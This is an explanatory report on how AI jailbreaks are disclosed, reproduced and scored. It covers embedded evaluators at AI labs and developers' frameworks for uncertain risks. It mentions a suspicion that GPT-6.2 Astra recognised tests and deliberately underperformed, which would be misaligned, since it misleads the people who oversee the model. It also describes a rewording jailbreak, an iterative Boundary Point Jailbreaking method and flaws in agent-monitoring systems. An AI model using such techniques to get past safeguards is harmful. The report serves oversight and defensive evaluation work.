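Employees have more to lose than outside testers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Balesni is a party to the dispute, but employees who believe him may stay silent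 even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research could add to that fear. NPR reported that if an employee outside an approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to people outside the list, but that is little help to an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

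### Reporting channels since June

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also announced a new programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies. Researchers can use the programme to submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

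Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. It set no deadline in hours or days and did not say which agency it would tell first. Anthropic will decide for itself which jailbreaks are significant, so a tester who thinks the company has misjudged one still needs a separate route to officials. Publishing the number of reports and its response times would let outsiders see how well the system works, but the company did not commit to publishing either.

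The company also agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse created under the executive order of June 2. Moussouris says the White House had launched it by mid-July to coordinate scans, validate findings and prioritize repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse should help with software flaws that AI models find, but it is less clear whether a tester could use it to report a jailbreak of the models themselves.

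### The embedded evaluators, as of December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The main argument for such access, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), was that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

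By early December Anthropic had gone considerably further than OpenAI. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

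OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes something close to coordinated disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, and the evaluators then published a summary in October. But they had not verified the patches and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

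These arrangements differ most in what the public gets to see. The table compares them with Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, which was due to start in early December.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can publish | What the company can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| **METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August** | A broad summary | The full report, and sensitive details in the summary |
| **METR at Anthropic, since October** | Its own assessments, without prior approval | Narrow categories such as customer data; METR can describe and dispute the cuts |
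| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Results that Anthropic agrees to release | Any result |
| **Transluce at OpenAI, from December** | A report on released models | Results on internal-only models, and other non-public information |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will report which access requests the company refused. METR's next alignment assessment at OpenAI will cover a single large training run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four planned assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

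AI companies limit evaluators' access partly because they fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, as CNA notes. But these limits can also leave an evaluator without a firm finding to report. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described the group's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

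Embedded evaluators usually find problems before the public or the government does, so it matters whom they can tell. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there too. Its published terms do not provide for telling the government about an urgent danger. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors share full reports with regulators in some cases, which would give officials evidence from someone other than the developer or a competitor.

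## How can a disputed finding be checked?

An official or developer who receives a report of a jailbreak needs to know whether the technique works, what it adds to the tools attackers already have, and how widely it applies. The main checks are to repeat the test, run the same task on other models, try the technique on other tasks, ask independent experts to review the evidence, and test again after a fix. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 went through most of these checks, but largely in private.

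### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's paper is unpublished, and the fullest description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who read it at Anthropic's invitation and reviewed it for Luta Security. The researchers used code from open-source programs with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". Fable 5 complied, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

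Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, as Kahn pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026), so an attacker could paste in a program that other people use and learn its weaknesses from the repairs. A test script may also contain an attack, because one way to test a repair is to run the attack it should stop. That may be why Moussouris described scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

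### Repeating the test

Having someone else repeat the test guards against simple mistakes, such as testing the wrong version or misreading an answer. A careless tester could easily credit Fable 5 with an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to that model. Responses to the same prompt also vary between attempts, so a single success is poor evidence of how often a technique works.

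Both sides accept that Amazon's technique worked, but the public still doesn't know how often. An attacker could use a technique that works on nearly every attempt to search thousands of files, but would get much less use from one that usually fails and needs manual work each time.

Separate jailbreaks of the same model also confirm one another only if they use the same technique, which is easy to overlook. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions another researcher who claimed to have done so. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a claim by Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker whose methods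 included lookalike characters and fictional stories. If these people used different techniques, they did not reproduce Amazon's result, but their jailbreaks would be evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were weak in general, which would be more worrying.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process for such reports. Their staff would reproduce each attack and its variants, then try it on models from other companies.

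### Running the same task on other models

If a weaker model can do the same task, the jailbreak may have given its user nothing new. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. It also tried the single exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all eight produced it. The eight included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

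The result for Kimi is the most informative. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their own models, but Kimi is open-source, so attackers can run it on their own computers. If Kimi can write the same exploit, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep that exploit from anyone.

But these are the developer's own results, and its announcement omits the prompts, the number of attempts and the success rates. The comparison would be unfair if, for example, Anthropic had pointed the weaker models to the faulty lines but had Fable 5 search a whole program. Outsiders could easily check the comparison if they had Amazon's test files, since the weaker models are widely available.

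A bigger problem is that Amazon's task may have been too easy to reveal the danger officials feared. When a small model and a leading model both pass a test, the test can't show how much better the leading model is. Some of the flaws were already public, and the models' training data may have included them. Anthropic's results are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence of what Fable 5 would have done with the same request and a difficult program whose flaws nobody had found.

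Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would help, because Mythos 5 shows roughly what Fable 5 could do if a jailbreak removed its protections. A tester could give a set of hard, unpublished flaws to Mythos 5, to Opus 4.8, and to Fable 5 with Amazon's wording. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, its safeguards would still be holding back the dangerous ability. If it matched Mythos 5, officials would have been right to worry. Amazon's researchers did run a Mythos model, but public accounts of their paper do not include how its results compared with Fable 5's.

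Evaluators also have to decide which existing tools to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, calls this choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The right baseline also changes over time, because an advanced hacking ability can become a routine defensive tool, as the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. Someone who repeats Anthropic's comparison next year, with newer rival models, could find less uplift even if Fable 5 has not changed.

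### Trying the technique on other tasks

A jailbreak may also work for other kinds of attack, such as writing ransomware, or for harder versions of the same task. Amazon's wording seems unlikely to work for many other kinds of attack, because a request for ransomware is hard to disguise as a request to repair faulty code. Harder versions of the same task are a more realistic concern, because a request to fix a program looks the same whether the flaws are trivial or so obscure that only a top expert would spot them.

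In July, Anthropic said it wants Fable 5 to find only flaws that other widely available models can also find. To enforce that rule, the safeguards have to judge how hard a flaw is to find as well as what the user asked for. Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether Amazon's technique got past that limit, and neither has published tests of the technique on harder code.

Testers have turned limited jailbreaks into broader ones before. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic still reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked only for a limited range of requests.

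An attacker can also use partial successes to build a stronger attack. UK AISI showed how in February 2026 with a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker starts with harmful requests that the model refuses and adds random distortions to the text until some requests get through. The attacker then keeps adjusting a piece of attack text to raise the share that gets through, while removing the distortions, until the model answers the undistorted requests. Amazon's technique was a simple change of wording, and nobody has shown that it would help build a stronger attack in this way.

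Testers can also search for universal jailbreaks. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as hacking or biological weapons. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and, judging from the unsuccessful search, would cost more than $14,200 on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

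FAR.AI tested all four models with the same attacks under the same conditions. This is an advantage because developers usually compare a model's safeguards only with those of its previous version, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But FAR.AI published its results in late July, four weeks after Anthropic put the repaired Fable 5 back online, so they are weak evidence about the version Amazon tested. An unsuccessful search for jailbreaks also does not prove that a model is secure. GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Fable 5 in the tests, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

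### Asking independent experts to read the evidence

Experts can notice that a test was unrealistic, or that a result that alarms officials is routine in their work, but they can judge only what the report contains. Moussouris, for example, read Amazon's paper, but nothing she published suggests she saw the government's own tests.

She concluded that Amazon's technique "is not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model that can find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. This is hard to accept literally, since Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. Her argument makes more sense as a claim about what the safeguards should block. Her experience gives her view on that question considerable weight, but other experts could reasonably disagree.

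Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They described Amazon's technique as a way to get code reviewed for security, not an offensive ability. They also said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could do similar reviews. According to Defense One (2026), they wanted future enforcement to give companies appropriate time to make repairs.

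Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday, June 14. Kahn reported about 100 the next afternoon, and SC Media counted 126 by about June 16. The total was rising so quickly that reports from the same day can give different numbers. Because most signatories had not read the paper, the later signatures added little evidence about what Amazon had found. The signatories were better placed to judge the rival models, which many of them used at work.

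The letter also had critics in the security industry. SC Media reports that Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security company Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted one another. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 also conflicts with the letter, since the company says the model finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other. The signatories didn't need to deny this, because their case depended on whether Amazon's technique gave users of Fable 5 access to that ability.

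### Testing again after a repair

After a fix, a tester can rerun the original technique to see whether it still works. Anthropic says that in the few cases where its new classifier fails to block Amazon's technique, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified the classifier's block rate of over 99%, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

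A good retest would include reworded requests, unfamiliar code and plenty of harmless requests. The harmless requests are needed because a classifier that blocked everything would also block the jailbreak every time. Even a thorough retest can't rule out every future jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt.

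A successful repair is also poor evidence of how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic had to block the technique to get its model back online, so it would have trained the new classifier even if it had been certain the flaw was trivial.

### The case for the government's alarm

The government's supporters can point out that Anthropic relied on safeguards when it released its most capable model to the public, and that within days Amazon researchers got past one of them with a three-word request. They can argue that a hostile government could do the same, as the administration reportedly believed.

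Anthropic replies that Amazon's technique reached only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin, and nothing dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of the flaw-finding, since Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. It is less convincing for the exploit demonstration, because the list of blocked activities that Anthropic published in July classes exploit development as high-risk, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, Fable 5's safeguards should have stopped the demonstration, even though every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. However, the list describes the safeguards as of July, and the June version may have followed slightly different rules.

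Government testers may also have seen more than Amazon did. eWeek reported that the NSA had concluded a user could remove Fable 5's safeguards. This could mean that the agency got the full abilities of Mythos out of Fable 5, which would be far more serious than anything Moussouris or Anthropic described. It could equally mean that the agency repeated Amazon's result. The NSA has not published its tests.

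Officials also had reason to worry that a universal jailbreak might follow. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which UK AISI tests hacking ability, according to Kahn, and a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have offered much of that ability to the public. AI Frontiers argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields such as hacking. These risks are a good reason to investigate a limited jailbreak quickly, but a weaker reason to treat it as a universal one, especially since Anthropic reported that its internal and external testers had found no universal jailbreak.

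Most of the evidence that could settle the matter is still private. Amazon has not released its paper, so outsiders do not know the exact prompts, how many flaws the researchers used or how often the technique worked. The government has not released the results from CAISI or the NSA. The five other companies that reportedly warned officials have not described their tests. It would help even if officials said only whether the technique found any flaw that other public models had missed, which they could do without revealing how to repeat the attack.

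### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of a shared scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

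An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor scores capability gain first, and if it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise a provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result or exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to patch.

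The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding. The scores are the author's own, based on the public descriptions of the paper. Only capability gain has a number, because it determines the result.

| Criterion | What it measures | Score for Amazon's finding (author's own) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0. Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit |
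| **Breadth** | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Low. It worked on several flaws, but only for finding and fixing them |
| **Ease of weaponization** | How little effort and prompting skill an attack takes | Medium. The prompt was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Highest. It used three ordinary words, which were public by June 15 |

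The finding is therefore CJS-0. But this result depends almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison with other models. If the same request had helped Fable 5 find obscure flaws that no other public model could find, the capability gain could be as high as 4. The other criteria would then count too, and an easy, widely known technique would raise the level further.

In Anthropic's own example, a jailbreak's score depends heavily on what other tools can already find. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell at that time would have scored highly, because the draft assumes that no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's researchers ran part of their test on publicly known flaws, and that part would have shown little capability gain however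 good the model was.

### Criticism of the scale

Anthropic drafted the scale soon after its model had been offline for 18 days. The scale makes capability gain decisive, and Anthropic had used the same criterion to argue that Amazon's finding was minor. The criterion could still be right, and people outside Anthropic use something similar. CNAS proposes a scale with four criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain it. CNAS also treats abilities that are already available as less serious. But its scale has no rule that ends the scoring at zero, so an assessor would have to consider the rest of the evidence.

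Resilient Cyber argues that companies should not own the scale others use to judge their models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint, though it agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor and admits that it knows very little about the details. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body do the work, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is not neutral either, as a founding member of that project.

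A single score also leaves out where a company is using the model. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can control a company's live systems, where the same technique could do more damage. Security teams had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 rating for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. CVSS scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that considers more context.

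Because the scale measures a jailbreak against existing tools, the same jailbreak will score lower as freely available models get better at hacking, even though an attacker can do just as much harm with it. The scale is therefore useful for deciding whether to restrict a particular model, but a run of low scores would not prove that hacking with AI had become less dangerous.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Kumari, in *Explained*, describes as an attempt to give developers a common measure. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it. Like the draft, the new framework has four criteria and uses capability gain to limit the overall rating, but it scores each criterion from 0 to 3. A jailbreak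 gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. For Fable 5, the comparison would be with something like Mythos 5.

The Forum also warns that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers can ignore it. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The new version doesn't resolve the objection about who owns the scale, because the Forum's members are AI developers.

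### Which disputes the evidence settles

The evidence settles the dispute about measurement, since Anthropic and the government both accept that Amazon's technique worked. It also mostly settles whether the finding is out of date. Anthropic's tests indicate that the exact technique has rarely worked since the repair, although variants might.

The dispute about marginal uplift is only partly settled. Anthropic's comparison and the signatories' experience with other models both suggest that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they did not already have. Nobody has published a test of whether the same request would have got the model to do harder and more dangerous work.

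Tests alone can't show whether the response was proportionate, but on the public evidence the alarm was probably a false positive. The bypass was real, but the demonstrated danger was too small to justify withdrawing two models from every user. The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was especially weak because Amazon's finding concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. Suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos might have justified restricting it, but that would have been a separate alarm needing its own evidence. There would be good reason to reverse this judgement on Fable 5 if a government test showed that Amazon's technique led the model to flaws that only Mythos could otherwise find.

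## What do developers do when tests cannot rule out a danger?

The US government took Fable 5 offline after Amazon's researchers demonstrated a way past its safeguards. Developers have restricted their own models on less evidence, in several cases only because they could not show that a model was safe. Each company's safety framework determines much of its response, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different rules for uncertain cases.

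### How doubt becomes a restriction

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. If tests could not settle this, the model had to have stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), even if no test had shown that it had reached a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

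ASL-3 protections cover both theft and misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) includes early plans for them. To prevent theft, more than one person would have to approve access to the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. To prevent misuse, classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time, and slower systems would search afterwards for anything the classifiers had missed. Staff would retrain the classifiers when someone found a new jailbreak.

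Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version keeps capability thresholds but relies more on published Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models. It also includes recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April the company clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to, which leaves a pause largely to its own judgement. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

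Anthropic had already found it hard to keep proving that its models were below a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, a precaution similar to the one it would have had to take if the model had crossed the threshold.

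OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

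*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details when it faced a possible Critical model in August 2026. It also has a separate document for complying with EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same test result could matter under one document and not the other.

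Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protections. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Staff then study how close the model is to that level and draw up a response, usually more safeguards.

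One of Google DeepMind's risk thresholds applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model might seriously undermine human control, given how well the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight. The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from letting its own staff use the model for sensitive work.

OpenAI has the strictest rule on the burden of proof, but it covers training and testing rather than release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company's safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a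 false positive. The rule is practical because the staff have the logs at hand and a short interruption affects no customers. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### How a restriction ends

The three companies have written much more about adding safeguards than about removing them. The table compares their current approaches.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
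|---|---|---|---|
| **What prompts action?** | A capability threshold or the company's own view of the risk | A High or Critical rating | An alert threshold, then a critical level |
| **Who decides?** | The company; its trust can request an outside review | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| **What can lead to a release?** | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safeguards that leave an acceptable risk |
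| **Can the company reconsider the alarm?** | Yes, by updating its risk assessment | Yes, by rating the model again | Yes; it can also move the alert threshold |

A company can add protections and release a delayed model without ever finding out whether the danger was real. The new protections may then stay in place indefinitely. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment after the company upgraded a model to ASL-3, but its purpose was to check whether the model needed even more safeguards, not whether the company could remove some.

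Google DeepMind has the most explicit procedure for an alarm that came too early. If staff find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they can update the alert threshold. This makes sense because the company deliberately sets the alert early. But a company under pressure to release a model could change the threshold to suit itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the framework's section on governance thin and criticises the lack of outside accountability.

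Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker protections, the company may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. OpenAI likewise allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Either company could relax a restriction because a competitor was less careful, even if its own finding was correct.

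### Precautions in biology

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold for these safeguards was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model could give such help. It had been able to rule out the danger for every earlier model. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with ordinary safeguards.

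Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The result was worrying, but a good written plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon. Anthropic called the restriction provisional and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

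OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations for biological threats and prepared to act against users who tried to misuse it.

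Both companies released their models on the planned day, with extra safeguards that mainly affected a narrow set of scientific requests. The safeguards could also affect biologists with legitimate questions, but for most people they were far less disruptive than losing the model altogether, as happened with Fable 5.

### The trial with 153 novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some used AI models and the others used only the internet as they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

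Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it succeeded, so these percentages are weak evidence that AI doesn't help. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost the same.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with a result. For these counts, the interval runs from AI lowering the completion rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. In relative terms, AI could have cut the chance of success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The trial can't rule out either possibility, and a safety team would respond to them very differently.

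AI may have helped slightly on individual tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

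The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the companies' precaution. It did not show that AI helped novices complete the whole process, but it could easily have missed a substantial benefit. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. The researchers could also have learned more from the same number of people by setting an easier final task that more of them could finish.

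The trial also measured average performance among ordinary novices, but companies worry about the rare person who is unusually persistent, already has some training or can recruit others. A model might help such a person a great deal without visibly changing the average. But if developers dismiss every reassuring trial because some exceptional person might have done better, they could never remove a safeguard on the basis of a trial.

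The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is more relevant to Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent than to newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse on the VCT, a virology test, the highest score the group had seen. One of Astra's answers on how to evade screening of DNA orders received full marks, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice.

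OpenAI no longer describes High in biology as only a precaution for its newest models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's November 2026 determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold. Outside evaluators disagreed about the model. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse than it could have. If he is right, the low scores are poor evidence of safety. Even if OpenAI is right about GPT-6.2 Astra, that would not prove that ChatGPT agent had the same ability 16 months earlier.

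### Claude Mythos Preview and its critics

Anthropic was more confident about the danger of Claude Mythos Preview than it had been about Opus 4. In April 2026 it released the model only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, much as OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The doubt was mainly about how much damage Mythos Preview could do outside the laboratory.

Some critics called the threat overblown. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often disputes AI companies' claims, argued that Anthropic's announcement had made Mythos sound more exceptional than it was. The security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the sections of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic said Mythos had found, and those models found many of the same flaws. AISLE sells its own system for finding flaws, so it had an interest in showing that customers did not need Mythos.

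AISLE's test also made the task easier by showing the models roughly where to look. The result suggests that Mythos was less exceptional at recognising flaws than Anthropic's announcement implied, but it doesn't show that a small model could search a whole program or turn a flaw into an attack.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Even 11% would be troubling, because an attacker can try again.

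UK AISI's result is strong evidence against the claim that Mythos could only spot isolated mistakes, because it confirms that the model could carry out a complex attack on its own. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A bank's security team might notice an intruder after the third step and cut off access, so the result doesn't confirm that the model could carry out such an attack against a well-defended company.

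The critics were right that the first announcement did not establish how the model would perform against real defences. Their argument was weaker if they meant that Anthropic had nothing unusual to worry about. A few months of limited access was a fairly mild response, since it gave defenders time to fix flaws and only delayed the public's access to a new product, though it gave the selected companies an advantage over everyone else.

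Anthropic did not withdraw its warning about Mythos when it released Fable 5 to the public in June. Fable 5's safeguards still restricted the most dangerous abilities, but in a different form.

### GPT-6 Astra, from possible to Critical

OpenAI treats a model as Critical in hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a broad goal.

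On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and the views of its experts. Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated only High, and OpenAI had first released it to a limited group at the government's request.

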